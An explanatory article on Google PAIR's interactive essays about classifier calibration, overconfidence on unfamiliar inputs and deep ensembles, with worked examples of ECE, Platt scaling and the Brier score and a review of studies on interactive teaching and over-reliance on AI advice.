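# Google PAIR's interactive essays on model calibration, uncertainty and ensembles

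## Google's interactive essays and what readers learn from them

People + AI Research (PAIR) is a Google research group that studies how people understand and use machine learning. It published two interactive essays for general readers about how far to trust the number that a machine learning model attaches to its answer. *Are Model Predictions Probabilities?* (March 2022) covers when that number can be treated as a probability. Its sequel, *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* (March 2023), covers models that attach very high numbers to wrong answers, and one remedy, averaging several models. Both essays run in a web browser and have diagrams that readers can change.

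### PAIR and its explorables

Google launched PAIR in July 2017. In the launch announcement, *PAIR*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2017) listed three groups the work should serve: the engineers and researchers who build AI, professionals such as doctors and farmers who might work with it, and everyday users. The first releases were two tools for engineers to inspect training data.

The AI Explorables followed in May 2020. They are interactive web essays in which the reader changes an example and watches the result. Pearce (2020), in *Go hands-on with interactive AI visualizations*, justified the series by saying that researchers explain the failures of AI systems in "dense papers filled with formulas", but that people who have never studied the field still need to be able to ask critical questions. The first two explorables dealt with fairness. In one, the reader tunes a model that diagnoses a disease.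 The other shows that hiding students' gender from a model that predicts their grades sometimes makes its bias worse. Pearce promised more on fairness, interpretability and privacy. Uncertainty was not on that list, so the essays of 2022 and 2023 widened the series somewhat.

Nithum Thain is the first-named author of both essays. Adam Pearce and Jasper Snoek are also credited on both, with Mahima Pushkarna on the 2022 essay and Balaji Lakshminarayanan on the 2023 one. Snoek and Lakshminarayanan were writing about their own field. Lakshminarayanan was the lead author of the 2017 paper that proposed deep ensembles, the averaging method at the centre of the 2023 essay, and both worked on Plex, a 2022 project on uncertainty in large models that the essay describes near its end. Readers therefore get an account from insiders with a stake in the methods, although the authors say that full ensembles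 need too much computation for many uses.

Google Research promoted the second essay in May 2023, when PAIR's two leaders reviewed the group's recent work in *Responsible AI at Google Research* (Dixon and Terry, 2023). They singled out the essay as an example of how the group explains machine learning to outsiders. Much of the rest of their post was about chatbots and image generators, which by then dominated public discussion of AI and are much more complex than the models in the essay.

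### The terms, on a supermarket scale

Suppose a supermarket scale has a camera and a program that identifies loose fruit as an apple, pear, lemon or orange. The program is a classifier, a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Its makers collected training data, thousands of photographs labeled with the correct name, instead of writing rules for telling the fruits apart. An automatic procedure then adjusted the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly matched the labels. For a new photograph, the classifier produces a score between 0 and 1 for each class, such as 0.92 for apple and small scores for the other three. Many people call this score the model's confidence. The scale prints "apple" and usually discards the score.

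Now suppose all the training photographs came from one shop in summer. By December the light is dimmer and the apples are a brown-skinned variety that looks rather like a pear. The photographs still show fruit, but the fruit looks different and appears in different proportions. This difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use is called distribution shift. Then a customer puts a tennis ball on the scale. Nothing in the training data resembles it, so it is an out-of-distribution input. The classifier has no class for "none of these" and can only divide its scores among four fruits, so it may well give lemon a score of 0.97.

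A classifier is overconfident when its scores are higher than its accuracy. If a scale that identifies fruit is right only 70 times in 100 when it gives scores near 0.9, it is overconfident by about 20 points. Agreement between scores and frequencies is called calibration, which PAIR's first essay explains with a rain forecast. A tennis ball that the scale mistakes for fruit is a harder case, because no amount of testing on photographs of fruit would reveal the error. PAIR's second essay gives a similar example, in which a digit-reading model mistakes a shoe for a 2.

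### Does the format teach?

The case for explorables rests on the idea that a reader who moves a slider learns something that a reader of plain text misses. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (Zhao, Michal and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in a controlled study of 605 adults in the United States. Thain is one of the paper's four authors, so the study is partly a developer's evaluation of its own product. However, the team registered its plan in advance and reported results unfavourable to the format.

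The researchers chose four explorables: *Fill in the Blank* (on language models), *Measuring Diversity*, *Measuring Fairness*, and *Datasets Have Worldviews* (on how dataset builders' choices affect a model's behavior). They included neither of the uncertainty essays. For each topic, about 50 people used the explorable, about 50 read a PDF with the same explanations but no interactive parts, and about 50 got no tutorial. Everyone answered multiple-choice questions before and after, based on real incidents such as a company using AI to sift job applications. One question was about the main problem and another was about what might fix it. The second test also included questions on topics the participant had not studied.

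Scores rose among users of the explorables on three of the four topics. On dataset worldviews, their scores went from 0.53 to 0.67, where 1 is perfect, but people with no tutorial also improved, from 0.46 to 0.58. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from seeing this sort of question a second time, or from an easier second set. The explorables did best on proposing remedies. On diversity, users of the explorable improved from 0.65 to 0.86, readers of the PDF from 0.62 to 0.74, and people with no tutorial from 0.69 to 0.72. On fairness, users of the explorable improved from 0.61 to 0.78 and readers of the PDF from 0.61 to 0.65. The largest reported gain was among readers of the plain-text PDF on dataset worldviews, who went from 0.37 to 0.70 at spotting the problem, compared with 0.46 to 0.65 for users of the explorable.

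Individual rises like these are a poor way to compare formats, because with so many of them some will look impressive by luck. Zhao and colleagues made a better comparison across all topics at once, adjusting for each person's score on the first test. Compared with users of the explorables, readers of the PDF scored 0.01 lower and people with no tutorial scored 0.04 lower. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily produce gaps of that size. The standard error was 0.03 in both cases, so the true advantage of an explorable over no tutorial could plausibly be as large as 0.10, or slightly negative. They conclude that interactive tutorials are at least as effective as static ones, but this is slightly too strong, because the PDF could plausibly be better by about 0.05.

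The evidence that learning carried over to other topics is stronger. Among people with equal scores on their own topic, those with no tutorial scored 0.14 lower on the unstudied topics than users of the explorables, a gap that chance would produce about once in a thousand tries. The gap between explorable users and PDF readers was 0.06 and not significant. So reading about AI probably helped people think about AI problems elsewhere, but it is unclear whether the interactive parts contributed. Transfer also counted as successful in the study when a group did about equally well on studied and unstudied topics. The explorables met that standard on three of four topics, the PDFs on two, and the group with no tutorial on one, which suggests that the standard is rather easy to meet.

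On the language-model topic, scores fell somewhat in all three groups. The decline among people who had read nothing suggests that the second test had harder questions, though the authors suggest that the probabilistic behaviour of language models is less intuitive than fairness or diversity. If they are right, readers may also struggle with the two essays about probability. Users of the language-model explorable rated their own AI literacy higher afterwards, at 3.77 on a five-point scale, up from 3.56. This was the largest rise in self-rating for any of the four explorables, even though language models were the only topic on which measured performance dropped.

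People who clicked more also did not reliably learn more. With time on the page held constant, most correlations between the number of interactions and improvement were weak or indistinguishable from zero. A few were moderate, such as the correlation of 0.36 between actions aimed at identifying the issue and improvement on fairness. The researchers infer that the quality of engagement matters more than the quantity, which may be true, but they counted clicks and scrolls and did not measure quality.

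### Other comparisons with text

Two other teams have compared interactive tools with ordinary teaching material, with different results. Bäuerle, Albus and colleagues (2020) built *exploRNN*, a browser tool about recurrent neural networks, a type of model for sequences such as text. They randomly assigned 37 students from a deep-learning course to the tool or to a text with the same information. The text group remembered more, scoring 80% on recall questions against 63% for the tool group. Both groups scored about 65% on comprehension. The tool group scored higher on transfer, meaning the use of the ideas in new situations, by 68% to 58%. This difference was not significant, and the abstract's claim that the tool is "particularly helpful for deeper understanding" has little other support. The recall result is also less certain than it looks, because the published p-value of .028 appears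 to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about .056.

The students clearly preferred using the tool. They rated it 4.4 out of 5 for likeability, compared with 3.3 for the text, and reported spending less effort dealing with the way the material was presented. Bäuerle and colleagues suggest that a smooth, step-by-step tool may create an illusion of knowing, so that people stop before they have learned the basics.

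The best result for interactivity comes from *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool that shows how GPT-2, an early language model, predicts the next word in a sentence. Users can type their own text and adjust the settings. Ninety people with little knowledge of generative AI studied either the tool, a well-known blog post or a well-known video series, then took a seven-question quiz without access to the material. The tool group got 73.3% right, significantly more than either of the other groups in one-sided tests. Before the quiz, the video group had rated their own understanding about as high as the tool group did.

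The studies may disagree partly because they compared different things. Zhao's PDFs and the exploRNN text kept the content and removed the interaction, which isolates its effect. Cho and colleagues compared their own tool with other people's teaching, so the two differed in writing, order and emphasis as well as format. They also dropped 38 of 128 participants for inattention or too little engagement, which is reasonable but leaves a motivated sample. One of their results still favours interaction, because scores were comparatively low on the one learning objective for which the tool had no dedicated interactive element.

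Readers may not use the interactive parts of an essay unless someone makes them. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, compared a newer tool with Transformer Explainer among 61 non-experts and found no detectable difference in knowledge between the two groups. Only 1 of the 29 people given Transformer Explainer wrote a prompt of their own, compared with 21 of the 32 given the newer tool. Both of PAIR's essays depend on readers dragging the thresholds and drawing on the digits, and some readers presumably scroll past these parts.

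### Understanding a model and relying on it

Even if the essays teach what they set out to teach, a reader who knows that models can be confidently wrong may still accept the next confident answer. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested this with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen students, chosen at random, read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. The other 17 read only a general introduction. All of them then tried eight mathematics puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Four of the recommendations were wrong in ways that a careful reader could catch.

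The students accepted wrong recommendations 52% of the time overall. The rate was 49% for those who had read the lesson and 56% for those who had not, which is not a significant difference. However, students who had read the lesson ignored 37% of correct recommendations, compared with 19% in the other group. The lesson made students more suspicious of the advice but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

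The title claims more than a study of 36 students can support. A rough 95% interval calculated from the published figures runs from a 27-point reduction in over-reliance to a 13-point increase, so the study could have missed a useful effect. The lesson was also a static text that took about four minutes to read. Puppart and Aru acknowledge earlier experiments that had the opposite result. In one of these, by Chiang and Yin (2021), a short warning that AI performs worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced over-reliance. This may be the most encouraging result in this literature for PAIR's essays, because the warning is close to the message of the second essay.

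Longer teaching that includes practice also looks more promising. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop in which they judged and revised exchanges with a chatbot. Two days later, the 76 pupils who had attended accepted badly specified prompts 52% of the time, compared with 67% for 40 pupils who had not. When they accepted one, pupils who had attended asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Which classes attended depended on the school timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start.

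Interrupting people as they make a decision may do more than any lesson beforehand. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students with open access to ChatGPT accepted its wrong recommendations 62.4% of the time, compared with 39.7% for students who used it with a reflection step. Reflection also lowered the overall rate at which students revised their answers towards the AI's advice, from 58.6% to 46.8%, but the difference was largest when the advice was wrong, a selectivity the Estonian students lacked.

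## The rain forecast: when a model's score is a probability

Google PAIR's *Are Model Predictions Probabilities?* opens with the question of whether you should buy an umbrella if a model gives tomorrow a score of 0.60 for rain. The whole essay uses one imaginary classifier, which gives each day a score for rain based on measurements such as temperature and humidity. The diagram shows each day as a rain cloud or sun, placed according to its score, so the reader can compare the scores with the weather that followed.

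### One threshold, then many

The reader starts with a single threshold. Days with scores above it are forecast as rainy and days below it as dry, and comparing these forecasts with the actual weather gives the model's accuracy. Most applications use scores this way, but doing so wastes information, because with a threshold of 0.4, scores of 0.6 and 0.9 lead to the same forecast.

Suppose the classifier gave ten days a score of 0.8, and six of them were rainy. It gave another ten days a score of 0.3, and three of those were rainy. With a threshold of 0.5, it was right on six of the first ten days and seven of the second ten, which is an accuracy of 65%. PAIR points out that accuracy is a sort of probability, the chance that a yes-or-no forecast is correct, but here it is 65% for every day, whatever the score was.

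In the next step several thresholds cut the scale into buckets, and the reader compares the average score in each bucket with the share of its days that were rainy. The gap between the two is the bucket's calibration error. Averaging the gaps, with more weight for fuller buckets, gives the expected calibration error (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use this formula:

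ECE = Σ (nᵢ / n) × |rᵢ − sᵢ|

Here n is the total number of days, nᵢ the number in bucket i, rᵢ the share of those that were rainy and sᵢ their mean score. For the twenty days above, the first bucket has a gap of 0.2 and the second has none, so the ECE is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.1. For classifiers with many classes, researchers usually apply the formula only to the highest-scoring class and compare its score with how often that prediction is correct.

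Ten days per bucket is very few, though. Even a forecaster whose 0.8 meant an 80% chance of rain would see six or fewer rainy days out of ten about 12% of the time.

### Adjusting the scores

PAIR then considers how to correct a badly calibrated model without retraining it. Any adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order doesn't change the model's decisions, provided the threshold is adjusted in the same way. PAIR's example is to square every score. In the twenty-day case, 0.8 becomes 0.64, 0.3 becomes 0.09 and the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.25, so the same 13 forecasts are correct. But calibration gets worse overall. The high scores, which were too high, are now only 0.04 from the observed frequency of rain, but the low scores, which were right, are now off by 0.21, and the ECE rises from 0.1 to 0.125.

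The reader then drags the boundaries between buckets to try to reduce the error. According to a footnote, the diagram replaces each score with "the mean of the bucket", but PAIR does not specify the mean of what. Using the mean score would leave the bucket's gap unchanged, because the ECE already uses the mean score. Using the share of rainy days would reduce the gap to zero, and is an established method called histogram binning.

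The exercise has two weaknesses. First, it creates ties: days with scores of 0.62 and 0.78 that land in the same bucket get the same adjusted score, so no threshold can separate them. This doesn't fully meet PAIR's own condition that an adjustment should preserve the order of the scores. Second, the reader adjusts and evaluates the scores on the same days. With one day in each bucket, histogram binning would give every rainy day a 1 and every dry day a 0. The ECE would be zero, but the adjustment would not help predict tomorrow's weather. In the blog post *Why model calibration matters and how to achieve it*, data scientists at Google warn against both problems and call for a strictly increasing calibration function fitted on independent data.

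PAIR names two standard methods, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, without explaining them. Platt scaling works on the logit z, which is the score on an unbounded scale: z = ln(p / (1 − p)) for a score p. The adjusted score is

q = σ(az + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

and a and b are the two numbers that make the weather on a set of held-out days most likely. If the twenty days were that held-out set, the answer would be a ≈ 0.56 and b ≈ −0.37, which turns 0.8 into 0.6 and leaves 0.3 at 0.3. An a below 1 pulls scores in from the extremes, and a negative b moves all of them towards dry. The fit is perfect only because there are two numbers to choose and two distinct scores to correct. Real miscalibration can follow a curve that no choice of a and b will match.

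Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. It requires only that a higher score never get a lower probability, and it picks the adjustment with the smallest squared error that meets this requirement. Suppose three neighbouring groups of days, equal in size and in rising order of score, had rain 20%, 50% and 40% of the time. The last two are out of order, so the method merges them at 45%. Isotonic regression therefore creates ties too. When the Google data scientists calibrated a model that predicts which users will turn off notifications, isotonic regression, unlike Platt scaling, slightly changed how well the model ranked users.

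*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. On yes-or-no tasks, Platt scaling applied to logits was among the three best on average. Methods based on buckets did well on ECE but often made the forecasts worse overall. For older kinds of model working on spreadsheet-like data, no method consistently beat leaving the scores alone.

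### What the buckets hide

A model can also have a low ECE when its scores are poorly calibrated. Suppose a bucket covers scores from 0.55 to 0.85. Half its days have a score of 0.6, and it rains on 80% of them. The other half have a score of 0.8, and it rains on 60% of them. The mean score and the share of rainy days are both 0.7, so the measured gap is zero even though every score is off by 0.2.

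Kumar, Liang and Ma proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) that, in general, bucketing can underestimate a model's calibration error but, with unlimited data, never overestimates it, because averaging within buckets lets errors cancel and never adds any. They also showed that for any fixed set of buckets there is a case where the measured error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49, on a scale that ends at 1. To test this in practice, they applied Platt scaling to an image classifier using 20,000 photographs and measured its calibration on 25,000 others. With 15 buckets, the number Guo and colleagues had used, the error appeared to be 0.02, but finer buckets showed that it was at least twice that.

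Finer buckets each hold fewer days, so chance alone can produce gaps between the score and how often it rained. If a perfectly calibrated model gives a score of 0.6 on ten days, the share of those days with rain will differ from 0.6 by 0.12 on average. Kumar and colleagues recommend a correction for this that meteorologists had already devised. A published ECE can thus be too low or too high, and comparing two models by ECE only makes sense with the same buckets and similar amounts of data. PAIR's essay doesn't mention these problems and treats the bucketed figure as the calibration error itself.

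### A drier climate

In the essay's next step, rain becomes less frequent, and the calibration gets worse although the model and its scores have not changed. PAIR concludes that a model is usually calibrated only for a certain distribution of data. That is correct, but the essay omits an exact fix that exists for the simplest case.

Suppose it used to rain on half of all days and now rains on a quarter, but rainy days still produce the same kinds of instrument readings as before, and so do dry days. In the old climate, 100 out of 200 days were rainy. Say the model gave a score of 0.6 to 30 of the rainy days and 20 of the dry ones. That score was well calibrated, because it rained on 30 of those 50 days, or 60%. In the new climate, 50 out of 200 days are rainy and 150 are dry, so the model gives a score of 0.6 to 15 rainy days and 30 dry ones. It now rains on only 15 of the 45 days with that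 score, or about 33%.

The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem and is easiest in odds, the chance of rain divided by the chance of no rain:

new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds)

The old odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The base odds fell from 1 to 1/3, so the new odds are 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5, a probability of one third. In Platt scaling this is a = 1 and b = ln(1/3) ≈ −1.1, so the correction keeps the scores in order and requires only the new rate of rain, not new labeled days. Engineers sometimes cause the same shift on purpose. The team that built Google's notification model gave extra weight in training to the rare users who opt out, which distorted the probabilities. Reversing the weights was the obvious first fix.

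The rule fails if the rainy days change, for example if storms start to arrive in warm, dry air. Then the base rate is not enough, and a correction fitted to the old days may do harm. Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) report an example from materials science in *When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be the Problem*. Their models predicted properties such as the energy needed to form a compound, with error bars instead of class scores to show uncertainty. They withheld every compound containing fluorine from training, then calibrated the error bars on compounds like those the models had seen. One model's average error was 0.04 electronvolts per atom on familiar compounds and 1.09 on those with fluorine. One calibration method removed nearly all the miscalibration on familiar compounds, but on unfamiliar ones the original error bars matched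 the real errors better than the calibrated ones did.

The results were mixed, and in some tasks calibration also helped on unfamiliar compounds. Dale and colleagues suggest that calibration helps when errors on new data resemble those on old data, which a user generally cannot know beforehand.

### The constant forecast and the Brier score

PAIR's last step is a thought experiment in which it rains on half the days of the year. A model that predicts a 0.5 chance of rain every day would be perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, make the same point about forecasts taken from long-run weather records, which are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning they stay too close to the average.

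Badly calibrated scores can also be useful. *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) describes an image classifier that gives a score of 0.9 to pictures it gets right 80% of the time and 0.7 to pictures it gets right 20% of the time. A user with some labeled pictures could still find a cut-off of 0.8 and discard the less accurate half. Calibrated scores do provide reliable averages. For example, adding up a month of calibrated rain scores gives the expected number of rainy days in advance.

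To reward both qualities at once, PAIR recommends proper scoring rules but gives no example. The simplest is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If the true chance of rain is q, the expected penalty for announcing p is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster has no control over the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by honestly announcing q. Some other reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and y, and the chance of rain were 60%, the average penalty would be 0.48 for announcing 0.6 but only 0.40 for announcing 1.

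When every forecast in a group is the same number, the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier = Σ (nᵢ / n)(sᵢ − rᵢ)² − Σ (nᵢ / n)(rᵢ − r)² + r(1 − r)

The symbols are the same as in the ECE formula, and r is the overall share of rainy days. The first part is calibration error, but with squared gaps. The second is resolution, which measures how far the forecasts separate rainier days from drier ones. It is subtracted, so higher resolution improves the score by lowering it. The third is the base uncertainty of the weather. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper score splits in the same way. For the twenty days, the parts are 0.02 − 0.0225 + 0.2475 = 0.245. A constant forecast of 0.45 would have scored 0.2475, so this classifier barely beats a constant. Correcting 0.8 to 0.6 removes the first part and lowers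 the score to 0.225.

PAIR's further claim that under these rules "a better value must mean a better prediction", in both accuracy and calibration, is too strong. Four forecasters in a place where it rains on half of all days show this. Each forecaster except the first makes its two forecasts equally often.

| Forecasts | Rain that follows | ECE | Accuracy (threshold 0.5) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
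| 0.5 every day | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 80% or 20% | 0.1 | 80% | 0.17 |
| 0.75 or 0.25 | 75% or 25% | 0 | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 0.51 or 0.49 | 80% or 20% | 0.29 | 80% | 0.2441 |

The second forecaster is less well calibrated than the first but has a much better Brier score, because its higher resolution outweighs its overconfidence. Accuracy and the Brier score can also rank forecasters differently. The third forecaster has a better Brier score than the fourth, 0.1875 to 0.2441, but lower accuracy.

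A proper scoring rule guarantees only that forecasters cannot improve their expected grade by announcing anything other than the true probability. Under a strictly proper rule, any other announcement makes the expected grade worse. The better-graded of two imperfect forecasters may still be worse in some respects. PAIR's statement is closer to the truth, at least for calibration, when the comparison is between one model's scores before and after an adjustment. As Berta and colleagues explain, adjusting a finished model's scores cannot add resolution, so any real improvement in the Brier score must come from the calibration part.

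### Are neural networks overconfident?

Neural networks usually learn by minimising a proper scoring rule. In theory, this guarantees calibrated scores only at the exact minimum and with infinite data, as Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) note in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. PAIR does not take a position on whether real models tend to be overconfident or underconfident. Because of a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues, most researchers would for several years have said they were overconfident.

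"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" compared a 5-layer network designed in 1998 with a 110-layer network from 2016 on the same photographs. The old network's average score closely matched its accuracy. The new one was more accurate, but its scores were far higher than its accuracy. The paper's explanation is that a large network soon classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, and can then reduce its training penalty further only by raising its scores. In one run, the error on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse. A simple remedy called temperature scaling worked well on most datasets. It is Platt scaling with b fixed at zero, so a single number stretches or shrinks all the logits.

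The word "modern" in that paper's title refers to the networks of 2016. Minderer and colleagues later measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that some of the newest and most accurate were also among the best calibrated, particularly those that did not use convolutions, the sliding filters that the 2016 networks relied on. Within a family, larger models still tended to be slightly worse calibrated. But the general trend that Guo and colleagues had seemed to establish, in which calibration worsened as accuracy rose, had not continued.

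By 2025, some leading models were underconfident rather than overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The three most recent designs were underconfident on familiar images. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016, but this figure was calculated with 15 buckets, and the true error may well be higher. The study does not identify the cause of the underconfidence, which could be the architecture, the larger pretraining datasets or the training methods.

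Researchers have been slow to take this into account. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) still cites Guo and colleagues as having established that modern, accurate networks are systematically overconfident. A July 2026 survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, reflects the evidence more accurately. It reports that recent networks are often better calibrated without any adjustment than the older ones that prompted much of this research, and that overconfidence is not always the main fault.

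Underconfidence on familiar images is useful when the images change. Blur, fog and other damage lower a model's accuracy faster than its scores, so an underconfident model moves towards good calibration. Recalibrating it beforehand removes this benefit. For EVA, another of the recent designs, Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling fitted on clean images raised the ECE by 0.034 under the most severe damage. The class scores that PAIR's essay is about therefore have the same problem that Dale and colleagues found with error bars.

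None of these results carried over to medical images. When the team retrained four of the designs on ultrasound scans, X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans, the older pattern returned, and calibration error rose with classification error. They infer that the robustness on ImageNet came from pretraining on huge numbers of similar pictures, which few hospitals could match for their own scans.

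## The shoe read as a digit: averaging several models

Recalibration needs labeled examples of the inputs a model will receive, and nobody collects those for inputs they don't expect. Google PAIR's second essay, *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles*, is about these unexpected inputs. It uses a classifier trained to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Readers can draw on the images, turning an eight into a zero or a seven into a nine, and watch the scores change. Some later images are not digits, but the classifier still labels each one as a digit. One model classifies a shoe as a 2 with 100% confidence. PAIR calls a model "confidently incorrect" when it gives a wrong answer a very high score on an input unlike its training data.

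### Ten digits and no other answer

PAIR attributes the behaviour to the fixed set of classes. The last step of such a classifier turns ten logits, z₀ to z₉, into ten scores:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₀) + … + e^(z₉))

The scores always add up to 1, so the shoe has to be classified as some digit, just as the tennis ball had to be classified as some fruit. This explains why the classifier names a digit, but not why it is so confident. It could give every digit a score of 0.1, which would be a sensible response to a shoe.

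The confidence arises instead because training places almost no constraint on what a model does far from its training data, as PAIR mentions a little later. The logits for a shoe are more or less arbitrary, and the formula can turn a chance gap between them into a high score. If the logit for 2 happens to be 6 higher than each of the other nine, the score for 2 is 1 / (1 + 9e^(−6)), or about 0.98.

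### Averaging confident mistakes

PAIR's remedy is to train several networks and average their scores. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) described the method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, which became a conference paper in 2017. Each network is trained on the whole training set, with a proper scoring rule as its training penalty. The networks differ only in their random starting points and the order of their training examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend using five networks. They also tried bagging, an older method that trains each model on its own random resample of the data, but it made the results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually do better with more data.

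Suppose three networks look at the shoe. One gives 0.97 to 2, another gives 0.97 to 7 and the third gives 0.97 to 8, and each spreads the remaining 0.03 evenly over the other nine digits. The ensemble's score for 2 is

(0.97 + 0.0033 + 0.0033) / 3 ≈ 0.33

and its scores for 7 and 8 are the same. Three confident mistakes have become one unconfident answer, although no single network has become any more cautious.

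An ensemble's top score can never be higher than the average of its members' top scores. The ensemble's score for any class is the average of the members' scores for that class, and no member's score for a class is higher than its own top score. The ensemble's top score equals the average of the members' top scores only when all the members have the same top class. Otherwise it is lower, which helps if the members are overconfident, as they are about the shoe.

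Averaging also improves the Brier score. McAfee and Barnes (2025) show in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* that an ensemble's Brier score is lower than its members' average by exactly the variance of the members' scores. For example, suppose two rain models give scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and it rains. Their penalties are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13, while the ensemble's score of 0.7 has a penalty of 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of 0.9 and 0.5. If it stays dry, the average penalty is 0.53 and the ensemble's is 0.49, so the difference is still 0.04. An ensemble's Brier score is therefore never worse than its members' average, although the best member may do better.

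### Red and blue points

PAIR explains why ensembles work with a simpler problem, in which a model predicts whether new points on a flat surface are red or blue. A single model has a sharp boundary, and even points just beside it get extreme scores. As the reader adds models, their boundaries cross the surface at slightly different angles. Averaging their scores produces a band of intermediate scores between the two colors, which gets wider farther from the training data.

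This picture is accurate inside the band but could mislead readers about the rest of the surface. Take three linear models with these logits for red, where x is the distance to the right of the center and y the distance above it:

2x + y,  2x − y,  2x + 2y

Three steps above the center, the three models' logits are 3, −3 and 6. Their scores for red are 0.95, 0.05 and almost 1, which average 0.67. Thirty steps up, the scores are practically 1, 0 and 1, and the average is still 0.67. Three steps to the right of the center, all three logits are 6 and the scores are all 0.998. Thirty steps to the right, the average is practically 1.

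Far from the data, each linear member's score approaches 0 or 1, so the ensemble's score settles at the share of members that predict red in that direction. In the roughly 60% of directions where all three members agree, the ensemble remains fully confident however far away the point is.

PAIR also shows models whose boundaries are made of several straight pieces, and says that their ensembles are even more uncertain far from the data. It warns that the effect depends heavily on the type of model. For instance, moving one blue point to the lower right produces very different boundaries in the two types. But the same limit applies to ReLU networks, the most common networks with such boundaries, because they become linear functions far enough out in any direction.

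Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested this on artificial data with two classes of points on a plane. Because they generated the points, they knew the true frequency of each class everywhere. They compared four neural network methods, including an ordinary ensemble, with two Bayesian methods that do not use networks. All six were reasonably well calibrated within 20 or 30 units of the center, where most of the training points lay.

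They then tried points 80 to 120 units out, and others 700 to 1,000 units out. The network methods gave extreme scores at both distances. The ensemble's members agreed almost perfectly, except in one case where some diverged. A Gaussian process, one of the two Bayesian methods, gave scores near 0.5, which is desirable where there is no data.

The layout of the data probably made agreement more likely. The classes formed overlapping rings, and the outermost points belonged mostly to one class in every direction, so each network could extend the same answer outwards. When Grefsrud and colleagues made the two classes identical, the ensemble's scores far from the data varied greatly with direction, much as they do for the three linear models. The authors warn against generalizing beyond their three small datasets and the methods they tried. Digit images also have hundreds of dimensions instead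 of two, so networks have many more ways to disagree.

### Ensembles on changed and unfamiliar data

Some evidence from realistic data is more favorable. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared ensembles of ten networks with several other methods. Snoek and Lakshminarayanan, two of the PAIR essay's authors, were also senior authors of this study. The team altered photographs with 16 kinds of damage, such as blur, each at five strengths. The methods had similarly low calibration errors when the damage was light, but the ensembles were the most accurate and the best calibrated when it was heavier. Results kept improving as ensembles grew to 50 networks, but five networks gave most of the benefit.

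Ovadia and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they trained classifiers on MNIST digits and tested them on Not-MNIST, a collection of letters, which is close to PAIR's example of the shoe. They found that most of the methods gave confident wrong answers, and they single out a Bayesian method, not the ensemble, as the exception. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had reported that ensembles express more uncertainty on unfamiliar data, which may well be true even if many of the confidence scores are still far too high.

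McAfee and Barnes provide the best evidence here that disagreement can reveal a change in the data. They trained networks on a simulated climate to predict El Niño, the recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, up to 24 months ahead. The networks sorted conditions into four classes, from the coldest quarter to the warmest. One ensemble of 100 networks learned from the simulated years 1850 to 1949, another from the years up to 2024 and a third from the years up to 2098. The researchers then tested all three on other simulations of the same period.

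From about 2040, the members made worse predictions and disagreed more. Both changes were larger in the two ensembles that had not trained on the later years. For forecasts more than about ten months ahead, the individual networks became slightly more confident on average as their predictions got worse, so a user with only one network would have had no warning from its scores.

The two studies changed the data in different ways, which may be why this result seems to contradict the results on artificial data. McAfee and Barnes removed the average warming from the inputs, so the main change was in how much temperatures, ocean heat and winds varied around their averages. Such inputs are unusual but still near the training data, whereas Grefsrud and colleagues tested points several times as far out as nearly all of their training data. In McAfee and Barnes's study, disagreement also did not closely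 track the size of the errors. It rose most for the shortest forecasts, while the errors grew relatively more for forecasts five to ten months ahead. The study's future data also came from the same climate model as its training data.

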